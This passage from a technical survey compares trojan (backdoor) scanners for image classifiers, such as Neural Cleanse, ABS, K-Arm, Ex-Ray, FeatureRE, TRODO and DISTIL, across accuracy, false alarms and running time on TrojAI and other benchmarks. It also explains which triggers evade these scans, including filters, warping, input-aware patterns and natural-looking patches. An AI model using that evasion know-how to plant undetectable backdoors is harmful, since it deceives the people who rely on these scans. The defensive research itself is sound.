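| Round 3, patches | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
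| Round 3, filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| Round 4, patches | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| Round 4, filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

Ex-Ray removed at least 78% of the false alarms in every row of the table. On fourth-round patches, it also raised the number of missed trojans from 6 to 38. Liu and colleagues call the loss of real detections small, but whether it is small depends on how much harm a missed trojan would do.

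Ex-Ray's benefit is clearer where trojans are rare. At the second-round rates for patches, a platform with 10,000 networks, 100 of them trojaned, would get about 92 correct alarms and 3,900 false ones from ABS alone, compared with about 72 correct and 340 false with Ex-Ray. The true error rates may be slightly higher, because Liu and colleagues chose the size limits for ABS using the same networks. On the competition's hidden test networks, however, ABS alone had an AUROC of only 74% in the second round and 55% in the fourth, against about 90% with Ex-Ray.

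Ex-Ray can produce both false positives and false negatives. In one clean network, two signs were so alike that almost any small disturbance made the network classify one as the other. The recovered pattern did not resemble the difference between the signs, so Ex-Ray reported a trojan. In a trojaned network, the victim and target signs differed mainly in whether their border was red or white. The attacker's trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray classified it as a natural feature.

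An attacker can cause the second kind of failure on purpose. Liu and colleagues cut patches of 80 to 200 pixels from a picture of a dog and used them as triggers for the label "dog". ABS with Ex-Ray found all the trojans with the two smallest patches, but only 80% with the 160-pixel patch and half with the largest. Liu and colleagues point out that the largest patch already makes clean networks label 70% of pictures "dog", so an attacker gains less by planting it. But an attacker who needs the trigger to work nearly every time may still find it worthwhile.

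### Comparing the alarm rules

Every scanner needs a criterion for raising an alarm. Neural Cleanse uses its anomaly index to look for an outlier among the classes of one network. K-Arm compares the size of the smallest trigger it finds to a fixed threshold. ABS's REASR is best compared with a threshold set on networks already known to be clean or trojaned.

| Rule | What it needs | With more classes | With larger pictures |
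|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier within one network | Several classes, most of them untouched | More classes can look extreme by chance | Little change if all masks grow in proportion |
| Fixed size | A size suited to the task | More pairs have a chance to fall below it | The same size covers a smaller share of the picture |
| Calibrated on known networks | Networks with similar classes, pictures and architecture | Needs recalibration | Needs recalibration |

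When a scan searches for a trigger between each pair of classes, a fixed size threshold produces more false alarms as the number of classes grows. If each clean pair independently has a 0.1% chance of yielding a trigger below the threshold, a clean network with ten classes (90 pairs) has about a 9% chance of raising a false alarm, and one with 23 classes (506 pairs) has about a 40% chance. Searches for universal triggers can show the opposite trend, because labels with no planted trigger get harder to reach as the number of classes grows.

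Scaling a fixed size threshold to the area of the picture does not solve the problem either. TrojAI pictures have 49 times the area of a 32 × 32 picture, so K-Arm's threshold of 300 would shrink to about 6 for the smaller picture. But the trigger that Wang and colleagues recovered from their trojaned traffic-sign network had a norm of 14.7, so the scaled threshold would miss it.

Calibration avoids such guesses but requires many networks. If a scan raises no alarms on 20 clean networks, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean networks with no alarms. The defender should also calibrate with the same number of clean pictures, limit on trigger size and number of runs as in the real scan, since all three affect the scores.

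### What to check after an alarm

A defender can first rerun the search from other random starting points. If the flagged label changes each time, the alarm is weak evidence of a trojan. If it stays the same, the network has a stable weakness, but not necessarily a planted one, since natural patterns such as the wing also recur.

She should then test the recovered pattern on pictures that the search did not use. This exposes patterns that fit only the few pictures used in the search. But a natural feature can also pass the test easily, as the ImageNet patch did on 50,000 pictures.

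Looking at the recovered pattern helps if it plainly shows a natural feature, such as antlers or the symbol from another sign, but often it doesn't. Liu and colleagues found patterns recovered from a clean and a trojaned face-recognition network equally hard to interpret, so a pattern that looks like noise is not evidence of tampering.

If the defender has an independently sourced network for the same task, she can test the pattern on it. Natural features of the data often work on other networks too, as the dog patches did, whereas an arbitrary planted trigger should have much less effect. Failure on the second network is weaker evidence of a planted trigger than success is of a natural feature, because a natural pattern may also depend on a quirk of one network.

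### Whether a natural trigger is a defect

Shen and colleagues argue that natural features should not count against a network, because any network that separates two similar classes will have them. *EX-RAY* adds that a scanner should keep false warnings rare, as a virus scanner does. The paper also suggests that publishers state how similar a network's classes are, so that users know which classes are easy to confuse.

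Wang and colleagues instead considered Neural Cleanse's extra labels a useful warning. Tao and colleagues went further and called natural triggers backdoor vulnerabilities, comparing them to unintentional software bugs. They examined 56 normally trained image and text networks and found 315 such vulnerabilities, with at least one in every network. An attacker with a copy of the network and a few images can find and exploit them without touching the training data. All six Ex-Ray authors also worked on this study, though Ex-Ray treats natural triggers as something to filter out.

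Dhonthi, Eiermann and colleagues (2023), in *AGNES*, also count accidental shortcuts as backdoors. In their example, biased training data cause a network to label any traffic sign "animal crossing" when the background is rural, which is a fault for a carmaker even if nobody intended it.

The two sides also disagree about whether natural triggers are inevitable. Tao and colleagues attribute them mainly to the composition of the training data and report that retraining removed the kinds they studied while lowering accuracy by less than 2%. Retraining was less effective in an earlier test in *EX-RAY*. Retraining five trojaned networks on recovered triggers raised the average trigger size from 19 to 97, but in five clean networks it rose only from 25.8 to 60.2, and accuracy fell further.

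Much of the dispute arises because scanners raise the same alarm for planted triggers and natural features. A pattern that changes a network's output, as in the age network that ABS flagged, is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

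## Accuracy and running time of the three scanners on the same models

Most direct comparisons of the three scanners come from the Purdue group that built ABS and K-Arm. Liu and colleagues compared ABS with Neural Cleanse in 2019, and Shen and colleagues compared K-Arm with both in 2021. The US standards agency NIST, which runs the TrojAI tests, provides the main outside check.

### ABS against Neural Cleanse

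Liu and colleagues ran ABS and Neural Cleanse on their collection of trojaned networks, most of which had triggers covering about 6% of the image. ABS received one image per class, while Neural Cleanse received either the same images or the full training set. Neural Cleanse's result depends on the random starting point, so they ran it five times with its default settings and averaged the results.

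In the table, the first figure in each cell is for patches and faint perturbations, and the second is for filters.

| Dataset and architecture | Neural Cleanse, one image per class | Neural Cleanse, full training set | ABS, one image per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 22% / 17% | 67% / 17% | 98% / 98% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 27% / 17% | 60% / 33% | 98% / 97% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 7% / 17% | 73% / 17% | 100% / 98% |
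| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 7% / 17% | 73% / 17% | 100% / 98% |
| GTSRB, NiN | 22% / 17% | 78% / 22% | 100% / 99% |
| GTSRB, VGG | 22% / 17% | 60% / 33% | 99% / 100% |
| GTSRB, ResNet110 | 33% / 17% | 67% / 33% | 98% / 100% |
| GTSRB, LeNet | 0% / – | 100% / – | 100% / – |
| ImageNet, VGG | Out of time | Out of time | 95% / 90% |
| VGG-Face, VGG | Out of time | Out of time | 100% / – |
| Age, small network | 0% / – | 0% / – | 100% / – |
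| USTS, Fast R-CNN | – | – | 100% / – |

The ABS paper calls all these figures detection rates, but the ABS figure is an average REASR, whereas the Neural Cleanse figure is the share of trojaned networks in which the scan flagged the true target label. If ABS recovered triggers from three networks that worked on 100%, 100% and 70% of the images, the average would be 90%, but a scan with a threshold of 88% would flag only two of the networks.

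The ABS averages also do not always match the scores published for the same networks. The three USTS sign detectors scored 97%, 77% and 98%, an average of 91%, but the comparison gives 100%.

ABS would probably still do best in a fair count, with thresholds chosen before the results were known, because its published scores for trojaned networks were above those for clean networks of the same architecture. The comparison also covers only trojaned networks, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

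On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse found 20% of the trojans with ten images and about 67% with all 50,000. With few images, it also finds small patterns for labels the trojan doesn't target, so the true target no longer stands out. Liu and colleagues tried other settings and artificially varied copies of the images, but these helped only a little.

### Why the limits on trigger size differ

Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the trigger on a CIFAR-10 VGG network. Neural Cleanse found every trigger that covered up to 4% of the picture, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none that were larger. The original Neural Cleanse paper, by Wang and colleagues, had reported much higher limits of 18% of the picture for handwritten digits, 19% for traffic signs and 39% for YouTube faces, though Liu and colleagues describe their result as consistent with it.

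A likely cause of the gap is that CIFAR-10 classes have strong natural features, such as wings and antlers. A fairly small pattern can therefore make the model predict a class that no trojan targets, so a planted trigger has to be even smaller to stand out. The number of classes cannot fully explain the gap, because the digits also have only ten.

The networks may also have learned their triggers differently. In Neural Cleanse's sample traffic-sign scan, the median mask had a norm of 64.5, about 6% of the picture. A 14 × 14 square covers 196 pixels, so Wang and colleagues' scan could probably detect it only because a small part of the square was enough to set off the trojan. If a network responds only when most of the trigger is present, the size limit for detection will be lower. The VGG network has 19 layers, far more than most of the networks in the original tests, which may have affected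 what it learned.

Neither set of limits is therefore reliable for a different network. A defender who can train a few networks could plant triggers of several sizes in them and see which triggers the scan finds.

### What ABS and Neural Cleanse cost to run

Liu and colleagues timed both scanners with one image per class. The times below are in seconds per network.

| Dataset and architecture | ABS, stimulating neurons | ABS, searching for triggers | ABS, total | Neural Cleanse |
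|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 35 | 80 | 115 | 330 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 120 | 180 | 300 | 820 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 40 | 300 | 340 | 740 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 270 | 1,000 | 1,270 | 1,370 |
| GTSRB, NiN | 144 | 90 | 234 | 15,800 |
| GTSRB, VGG | 300 | 260 | 560 | 30,200 |
| GTSRB, ResNet110 | 480 | 1,100 | 1,580 | 50,400 |
| GTSRB, LeNet | 120 | 100 | 220 | 1,256 |
| ImageNet, VGG | 4,320 | 600 | 4,920 | Out of time |
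| VGG-Face, VGG | 18,000 | 300 | 18,300 | Out of time |
| Age, small network | 200 | 100 | 400 | 417 |
| USTS, Fast R-CNN | 650 | 600 | 1,250 | – |

On networks with eight or ten classes, ABS was at most three times as fast as Neural Cleanse, and sometimes hardly faster. Both scanners run about ten searches on such a network, because ABS examines ten neurons and Neural Cleanse examines every class. On networks that recognize 43 classes of traffic signs, ABS was 32 to 68 times as fast for the three larger architectures. On VGG-Face, which has 2,622 classes, Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours, while ABS took about five hours and spent nearly all of that stimulating neurons.

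These times come from the one-image runs, in which Neural Cleanse did poorly, so they do not show how long it took to reach 60% to 78% with the full training set. They also depend on the machine and the settings. Wang and colleagues reported about ten minutes for the 43 traffic signs, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 21 minutes on a traffic-sign network that Wang's group had published.

### How TrojAI builds and runs its tests

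TrojAI provides a much larger set of networks. According to Reese and colleagues, NIST and its partners trained 19,264 for the programme's rounds, about half of them with trojans. In each round, teams receive a development set with the answers, then submit their detector as a self-contained program. NIST runs it on hidden networks without internet access, so teams can't inspect those networks by hand or adjust the program during the test.

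In the early image rounds, each picture shows an artificial traffic sign in front of a street scene. The trigger is a coloured polygon or, from the second round, sometimes a filter over the whole picture. Some triggers work only on one victim class, only in a certain position or only in a certain colour. The evaluators often also placed the trigger on pictures of other classes and kept the correct labels, so that the network would learn to respond to it only on the victim class.

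The evaluators also tried to make the networks accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so that detectors would not mistake ordinary weaknesses for trojans. False alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme. The Purdue team says natural triggers are common in networks not trained this way, such as those in the second round.

### K-Arm on 3,231 development networks

Shen and colleagues compared K-Arm with other scanners on the development networks from the first four rounds, leaving out those with filter trojans because some scanners could not handle them. The comparison also included TABOR, a trigger search that draws on methods for explaining a network's decisions, and DLTND, a trigger search that compares adversarial examples. Each cell in the next table gives accuracy (the share of networks classified correctly) followed by AUROC.

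| Scanner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72% / 73% | – | – | – |
| Neural Cleanse with shortcut | 71% / 72% | 51% / 54% | 58% / 61% | 55% / 55% |
| ABS | 67% / 70% | 62% / 57% | 71% / 56% | 79% / 55% |
| TABOR | 80% / 81% | 55% / 59% | 60% / 57% | 60% / 55% |
| DLTND | 85% / 86% | 60% / 62% | 65% / 61% | 65% / 64% |
| K-Arm | 90% / 90% | 76% / 77% | 79% / 80% | 82% / 81% |
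| K-Arm with pre-screening | – | 75% / 76% | 79% / 80% | 80% / 79% |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry test | – | 89% / 89% | 91% / 91% | 89% / 89% |

In rounds 2 to 4, clean networks were the majority because the filter trojans were left out but every clean network was kept. By the counts in *EX-RAY*, a program that called every network clean would be right 67% of the time in rounds 2 and 3 and 78% in round 4. ABS's 79% accuracy in round 4 is therefore hardly better than no scan, as its AUROC of 55% also suggests. K-Arm with both additions is more accurate than calling every network clean by 22, 24 and 11 percentage points in rounds 2, 3 and 4.

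The average times, in seconds per network, come from a single Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 graphics card:

| Scanner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 624 | over 30,000 | over 30,000 | over 30,000 |
| Neural Cleanse with shortcut | 508 | 3,708 | 3,483 | 3,210 |
| ABS | 543 | 1,527 | 1,435 | 525 |
| TABOR | 1,142 | over 32,000 | over 30,000 | over 35,000 |
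| DLTND | 1,110 | over 26,000 | over 29,000 | over 31,000 |
| K-Arm | 276 | 1,957 | 1,740 | 1,624 |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | – | 141 | 166 | 111 |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry test | – | 341 | 291 | 204 |

The scheduler alone does not make K-Arm faster than ABS in the later rounds, but pre-screening does.

Shen and colleagues say that K-Arm is 10.8, 8.6 and 4.8 times as fast as its fastest rival in rounds 2, 3 and 4, and that its best AUROC is 25 to 30 points higher than any rival's. The speeds come from the version without the symmetry test. The AUROCs come from the version with it, which is slower but still 4.5, 4.9 and 2.6 times as fast as the fastest rival.

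At the round 2 speeds, scanning 1,000 networks on one GPU would take about four days with the most accurate version of K-Arm, 18 days with ABS, and most of a year or longer with Neural Cleanse.

Shen and colleagues tuned K-Arm's settings on 40 networks from round 2, half of them trojaned. The tuning probably had little effect on the comparison, because those networks are about 5% of that round's set and K-Arm did equally well in rounds 3 and 4. But all four rounds use similar artificial signs, so the results are little evidence that the same settings would suit photographs or medical images.

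### The hidden test sets

NIST's servers also ran K-Arm and ABS on the hidden networks. The time limit applied to the whole set, and the table gives it as an average per network.

| Round | Hidden networks | Time limit per network | K-Arm AUROC | K-Arm time | ABS AUROC | ABS time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 864 s | 91% | 290 s | 70% | 523 s |
| 2 | 144 | 600 s | 90% | 290 s | 53% | 508 s |
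| 3 | 288 | 600 s | 91% | 232 s | 56% | 599 s |
| 4 | 288 | 600 s | 90% | 201 s | 48% | 229 s |

Neural Cleanse ran out of time in every round. ULP, a training-based detector, took a tenth of a second per network in round 1 but had an AUROC of 59%.

K-Arm ranked first in rounds 1 and 3 of the competition and second in rounds 2 and 4. The competition ranked entries by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong answers heavily. Giving every network a 50% chance of being trojaned yields a loss of 0.69, and the target was about half that. A detector that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has a loss of 0.33. K-Arm's losses were between 0.29 and 0.35, and it narrowly missed the target in round 2.

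Rankings based on this loss partly reflect how a team sets its confidence levels. Reese and colleagues describe a later round on detectors of malicious PDF files in which one team got the lowest loss by answering only 0 or 0.92. Another entry separated clean and trojaned networks better, with an AUROC of 99.2% against the first team's 95.8%, but had a higher loss.

The ABS scores in this table are for ABS alone. With Ex-Ray as a second stage, ABS did about as well as K-Arm on the hidden networks. *EX-RAY* reports 74% for ABS alone in round 2, compared with 53% here, so the settings evidently matter a great deal. The lower figures are not a good reason for a defender to reject ABS.

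The competition's hidden sets included filter trojans, which Shen and colleagues exclude from the attacks K-Arm is meant to detect. The K-Arm entry therefore probably did more than the published algorithm, and running that algorithm alone may not give the same results on filter trojans.

### ImageNet networks

Shen and colleagues also tested networks with 1,000 classes. Six had label-specific trojans from a hidden-trigger attack, which leaves the labels of the poisoned pictures correct, and seven had universal trojans made by neuron hijacking. The researchers mixed each group with seven clean networks.

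| Scanner | Label-specific: accuracy | Label-specific: time | Universal: accuracy | Universal: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | – | about two weeks | 71% | 61 hours |
| Neural Cleanse with shortcut | 54% | 48 hours | 64% | 12 hours |
| ABS | 100% | 108 hours | 100% | 82 minutes |
| K-Arm | 85% | 24 hours | 88% | 5.3 hours |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 85% | 33 minutes | 100% | under 4 minutes |
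| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry test | 100% | 67 minutes | – | – |

ABS was as accurate as the best version of K-Arm but took about 97 times as long on the label-specific group and 22 times as long on the universal one. Its perfect score on the universal group is unsurprising, because neuron hijacking concentrates the trojan in a few neurons, which ABS relies on.

The perfect scores come from very few networks. At 95% confidence, a scanner that catches all six trojans could still have a long-run miss rate as high as 39%, and one that raises no false alarms on seven clean networks could have a long-run false-alarm rate as high as 35%. The differences in running time are much more certain than the accuracies.

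### What the outside evidence adds

Reese and colleagues' 2026 report on TrojAI analyses the image rounds by team, so it does not give separate scores for K-Arm and ABS. The Purdue group was part of the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team. In round 4, the ten entries from this team that met the evaluators' quality threshold averaged an AUROC of 90.2%, in line with K-Arm's published score. The report also says K-Arm cuts scanning time by 62% to 99%, but this figure comes from the Purdue team's own chapter, not from an independent measurement.

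The evaluators also ran entries from one round on networks from other rounds. The team's round 3 entries did well on round 3, and several also did well on round 2, but none did well on round 4. Some of its round 4 entries worked well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3. Settings that suit one set of networks may therefore fail on the next, even when the images look similar.

Scores on the development networks can also be a poor guide to scores on the hidden ones. Three of the team's early round 4 entries did very well on the development networks and poorly on the hidden ones. The next entry did worse on the development networks but improved enough on the hidden ones to reach the target.

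By round 11, in September 2022, entries from six teams met the threshold. The Purdue group's team averaged an AUROC of 90.5%, while the best team averaged 95.9%. Across all six teams, detectors correctly classified about 76% of networks with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of those with more classes. They detected polygon triggers less reliably than filters applied to the whole picture. The six-team averages include detectors that do not search for triggers, so they may not hold for the three scanners.

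In round 4, detection accuracy changed by about eight percentage points depending on the share of training pictures poisoned with the trigger. The evaluators write in their analysis that detection was harder when the share was higher, but in their summary they list lower shares as the harder case. Their results therefore cannot settle whether ABS needs heavy poisoning, a dispute that Qiu and colleagues raised in their own tests.

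The report's study of detector settings covers detectors for object detection and PDF malware, so it does not fill the gap either. Some of those detectors are classifiers that need training. The learning rate had the largest effect on their verdicts, but K-Arm, ABS and Neural Cleanse have no such classifier to train.

### Choosing a scanner

The next table suggests which scanner to try first. The times are rough guides based on the Purdue group's hardware. ABS and K-Arm also need a threshold that the defender has checked on networks known to be clean.

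| Classes | Clean images | Suspected trojan | Computing time per network | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A few per class | Universal patch | Minutes | ABS or K-Arm, since Neural Cleanse cannot flag a two-class network |
| About 10 | Thousands | Universal patch, up to about 4% of the picture | Minutes to hours | Neural Cleanse, run several times |
| 10 to 50 | One or a few per class | Universal patch, possibly large | 2 to 30 minutes | ABS with a suitable size limit, followed by Ex-Ray |
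| 5 to 50 | 10 to 20 per class | Label-specific patch | 3 to 6 minutes | K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry test |
| 10 to 50 | A few per class | Filter | 2 to 30 minutes | ABS with its filter search, followed by Ex-Ray |
| About 1,000 | 10 to 20 per class | Universal patch | About 4 minutes | K-Arm with pre-screening |
| About 1,000 | 10 to 20 per class | Label-specific patch | About an hour | K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry test |
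| About 1,000 | 10 to 20 per class | Label-specific patch | Several days | K-Arm first, then ABS as a second check |

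## Trojans the three scanners miss and methods built to find them

Neural Cleanse, ABS and K-Arm work best on trojans triggered by a small patch that looks the same in every picture and leads to a single label. They also need clean pictures to test candidate triggers on. When a trojan or a defender's situation doesn't fit these assumptions, the scan usually finishes normally and reports that the network is clean.

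### Triggers that are not patches

Neural Cleanse and K-Arm look for fixed patterns, which would need a mask over much of the picture to imitate a photo filter. Such a mask is about as large as the masks for untouched labels, so neither an outlier test nor a size threshold flags it. Of the three scanners, only ABS searches separately for filters.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, look for the trigger's effect inside the network instead. Their scanner, FeatureRE, assumes that a trigger pushes certain activations in a late layer to nearly the same values, whatever else the picture shows. Suppose the layer had three neurons and the trigger always set the third to about 7. The first two would still vary, so the activations for all triggered pictures would lie close to a flat plane at height 7. The equivalent in a real layer, which has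 many more neurons, is called a hyperplane.

FeatureRE cuts the network in two at the last convolutional layer. The first part turns a picture x into activations A(x), and the second part turns activations into class probabilities. A mask m selects some of the activations, and c holds the values that the trigger should produce there. For a target label t, the search minimises

−log p_t((1 − m) · A(x) + m · c)

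To find c, FeatureRE also trains a small neural network, F, that alters whole pictures, and averages the activations A(F(x)) over the clean pictures. F can represent a filter or a distortion as well as a patch. Three limits keep the search from finding meaningless solutions:

- F may change a picture only slightly.
- The selected activations must vary little from one altered picture to the next, which is the hyperplane condition.
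- The mask may cover at most 5% of the layer.

FeatureRE reports a trojan if overwriting the selected activations sends more than 80% of the pictures to the target label. ABS also manipulates activations, but it relies on a single neuron. FeatureRE can use a group of neurons, so it may find some trojans that ABS misses because they are spread over many neurons.

Wang, Mei and colleagues gave each scanner ten clean pictures per class. Among their attacks, WaNet bends the picture slightly, and the input-aware attack uses a neural network to draw a different pattern for each picture. The table shows how many trojaned networks each scanner found.

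| Dataset and trigger | ABS | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10, filter | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| MNIST, WaNet | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

K-Arm raised no false alarms here, so all its errors were missed trojans. FeatureRE flagged one of the 20 clean networks in each CIFAR-10 test, one of ten on MNIST and none on GTSRB. FeatureRE's average accuracy of 93% covers only the four attacks in the table. On the other three attacks in the paper, and on a trojan with a different target for each class, it was 85% to 95% accurate, in tests of only ten or 20 networks.

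The recovered mask also helps repair the network. Reversing the sign of the selected activations cut the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26% and barely changed accuracy on clean pictures. Unlike Neural Cleanse's unlearning, this repair requires no retraining.

FeatureRE's accuracy drops sharply with fewer than ten pictures per class. It also searches every pair of source and target classes, or 1,806 pairs for 43 traffic signs. Its limit on F, like ABS's limit on trigger size, is a compromise between missing trojans and flagging clean networks. When Wang, Mei and colleagues loosened the limit from 0.15 to 0.35, FeatureRE found all 20 input-aware trojans but flagged three of 20 clean networks.

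A successor, UNICORN, also searches for a mathematical representation of the picture, such as its frequencies, in which the trigger is a fixed pattern. According to Reese and colleagues, its recovered triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.60% across eight attacks. This rate doesn't establish that UNICORN can tell trojaned networks from clean ones, since natural features can succeed as often.

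### Triggers that change with the picture

The three original scanners look for one pattern that works on nearly all the pictures they have. If the attacker's trigger is different in each picture, there may be no fairly small pattern that does this. Varying the trigger does not always hide the trojan, however. ABS and K-Arm still found about half of the WaNet trojans, so networks that respond to a slight bend in the picture evidently often respond to some fixed pattern as well. The input-aware attack hid its trojans much better.

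Shen and colleagues nevertheless count input-dependent triggers among those K-Arm should detect. In a small test, K-Arm's pre-screening step alone flagged all eight networks. Pre-screening only checks how high each label ranks on clean pictures, so it doesn't depend on the trigger's shape. The full scan has to find a fixed trigger below a size threshold, which probably explains why K-Arm found only two of the 20 input-aware trojans in the FeatureRE test.

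A defender who suspects such a trojan should therefore look at the ranking as well as the final verdict. The evidence for this is thin, because a method that catches eight trojans out of eight could still have a true miss rate as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Labels of similar classes can also rank high in clean networks.

### A different target for each class

In an all-to-all trojan, one trigger sends each class to a different label, such as the next label in the list. The trigger doesn't send pictures from all the other classes to a single label, so a trigger search has to check pairs of classes, as it does for label-specific trojans.

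One reply, UMD, recovers a trigger for each pair and checks whether it also works on other pairs. It relies on the attacker having used the same trigger throughout. TRODO, which Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, does not search for a trigger or a target at all. It tests how easily a network becomes confident about pictures that belong to none of its classes:

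1. It distorts clean pictures so heavily, by warping, rotating and pasting parts of them, that they no longer belong to any class.
2. It records the highest class probability the network gives each distorted picture.
3. It makes small changes to each picture, in ten steps, to raise that probability. The total change may not exceed a fixed limit.
4. It averages the increase over all the pictures and reports a trojan if the average is above a threshold.

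Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues reason that training on triggered pictures leaves "blind spots", where the network is confident about pictures unlike any it should recognise. In a preliminary test, they stamped real triggers on pure noise and found that this raised confidence much more in trojaned networks than in clean ones.

To set the limit, the defender trains a clean network of the same architecture on other pictures and finds the smallest amount of change that raises its average confidence to 50%. With ten classes, confidence on meaningless pictures starts at about 10%, so a typical clean network gains about 40 points. If the same amount of change takes the suspect network to 80%, it gains 70 points and looks trojaned.

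The paper proves that, for linear networks and an approximation of two-layer ones, sensitivity to small changes grows with the size of the trigger and the share of poisoned data. Large triggers, which Neural Cleanse and K-Arm tend to miss, should therefore be the easiest for TRODO to detect, although the proof does not extend to deep networks.

Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues tested TRODO on five image datasets with eight kinds of attack. For each dataset and each way of assigning targets, they used 160 trojaned and 160 clean networks. The next table gives average accuracy. TRODO-Zero, a version of TRODO, and MM-BD, an earlier scanner, use no clean images from the network's own task.

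| Scanner | One target label | A target for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 55.0% | 23.1% |
| ABS | 63.1% | 30.4% |
| K-Arm | 65.0% | 54.2% |
| MM-BD | 79.3% | 48.7% |
| UMD | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| TRODO-Zero | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| TRODO | 90.7% | 87.5% |

Some of the figures for the older scanners cannot be right as described. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues say they held ABS and K-Arm to a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, a scanner that missed every trojan would still be right about 95% of the clean networks, and so about 47.5% of all networks. ABS's 30.4% is far below this minimum. The right-hand column is therefore poor evidence of how badly ABS does on such trojans, although the scanner's design gives reason to expect poor results.

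The same paper tests adversarially trained networks, which are trained on slightly altered pictures and are harder to fool with small changes. For trojans with one target label, K-Arm's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 54.2% on these networks, while TRODO's fell from 90.7% to 87.3%.

TRODO's accuracy depends on which unfamiliar pictures it uses. For CIFAR-10 networks, it was 96.8% with similar photographs but 78.7% with pictures of clothing. Accuracy also depends on the 50% confidence level used to set the limit. Of seven levels tried, 50% was the best for four of the five datasets, but accuracy did not change smoothly around it. On CIFAR-10, it was 85.6% at a level of 40%, 91.0% at 50%, 81.0% at 60% and 87.5% at 70%. This suggests that the headline figures are partly due to a lucky choice of level.

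Even when TRODO is right, its result is harder to follow up, because the method gives the defender no trigger to test on other pictures, no target label and nothing to use for a repair.

### Scanning without clean pictures

A defender may have the network but no pictures from its task, for example when a medical classifier's training data is confidential. Liu and colleagues had already run ABS on artificial pictures generated from the network. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) starts from a picture of any one class, or from noise, and alters it to make the network's internal activations as large as possible. A trojan tends to let certain neurons reach unusually high activations, so the altered picture can expose it.

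MM-BD starts from random inputs and, for each class, finds how far that class's score can rise above the others. It then looks for an outlier among the classes, much as Neural Cleanse does with mask sizes. According to Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, MM-BD raises many false alarms when there are few classes and performs poorly with several target labels, but with a single target label it was as accurate as TRODO-Zero in their tests. TRODO-Zero uses distorted pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a general photo collection, and scores about 11 percentage points lower than TRODO.

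Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DISTIL* that searching among all possible pixel values for a trigger often finds adversarial noise, which fools clean networks too. Their scanner, also called DISTIL, recovers a trigger by restricting the search with a diffusion model, which generates a realistic picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step.

For each pair of source class s and target class t, DISTIL runs the generator for 50 steps. At each step it nudges the unfinished picture in the direction that increases

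log(p_t / p_s)

where p_t and p_s are the probabilities the suspect network gives the two classes. It also adds fresh random noise at each step, because adversarial patterns are fragile and a learned trigger should survive the disturbance. If the network is not confident that the finished picture belongs to class t, DISTIL tries again, up to five times. It then adds the picture to images of class s and measures by how much the average probability of t exceeds that of s. The highest result over all pairs is the network's score.

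DISTIL scores a trigger only by how well it transfers to other images, whereas Neural Cleanse and K-Arm measure its size. The paper's title describes the method as data-free, but only the search is, because the scoring step needs images of the source class.

Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues tested DISTIL on 100 clean networks and on BackdoorBench, a public collection of trojaned networks. The table gives accuracy for some of the CIFAR-10 attacks. The SIG attack adds a faint wave pattern to the whole of each image it alters.

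| Trojan | Neural Cleanse | ABS | K-Arm | TRODO | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 76.4% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 86.2% | 94.9% |
| Neuron hijacking | 52.5% | 49.2% | 82.7% | 76.4% | 86.1% |
| SIG | 52.0% | 56.5% | 63.8% | 84.8% | 92.8% |
| WaNet | 63.7% | 57.4% | 56.1% | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| Input-aware | 58.1% | 53.9% | 58.1% | 71.7% | 93.2% |

Over all 11 attacks and three datasets, Neural Cleanse averages 59%, ABS 58%, K-Arm 62%, TRODO 79% and DISTIL 88%. ABS's result on neuron hijacking is surprising because it had a perfect score on such networks in the K-Arm paper. The released ABS code may not have suited the networks in this comparison.

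The margins are smaller on TrojAI networks, most of which have patch triggers:

| Round | Neural Cleanse | ABS | K-Arm | TRODO | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.1% | 70.3% | 91.3% | 86.2% | 83.1% |
| 1 | 72.1% | 68.5% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 82.9% |
| 2 | 63.0% | 61.2% | 76.4% | 78.1% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 61.4% | 57.6% | 82.0% | 77.2% | 78.4% |
| 4 | 58.6% | 53.7% | 79.3% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| 11 | 52.9% | 51.4% | 61.7% | 61.3% | 80.4% |

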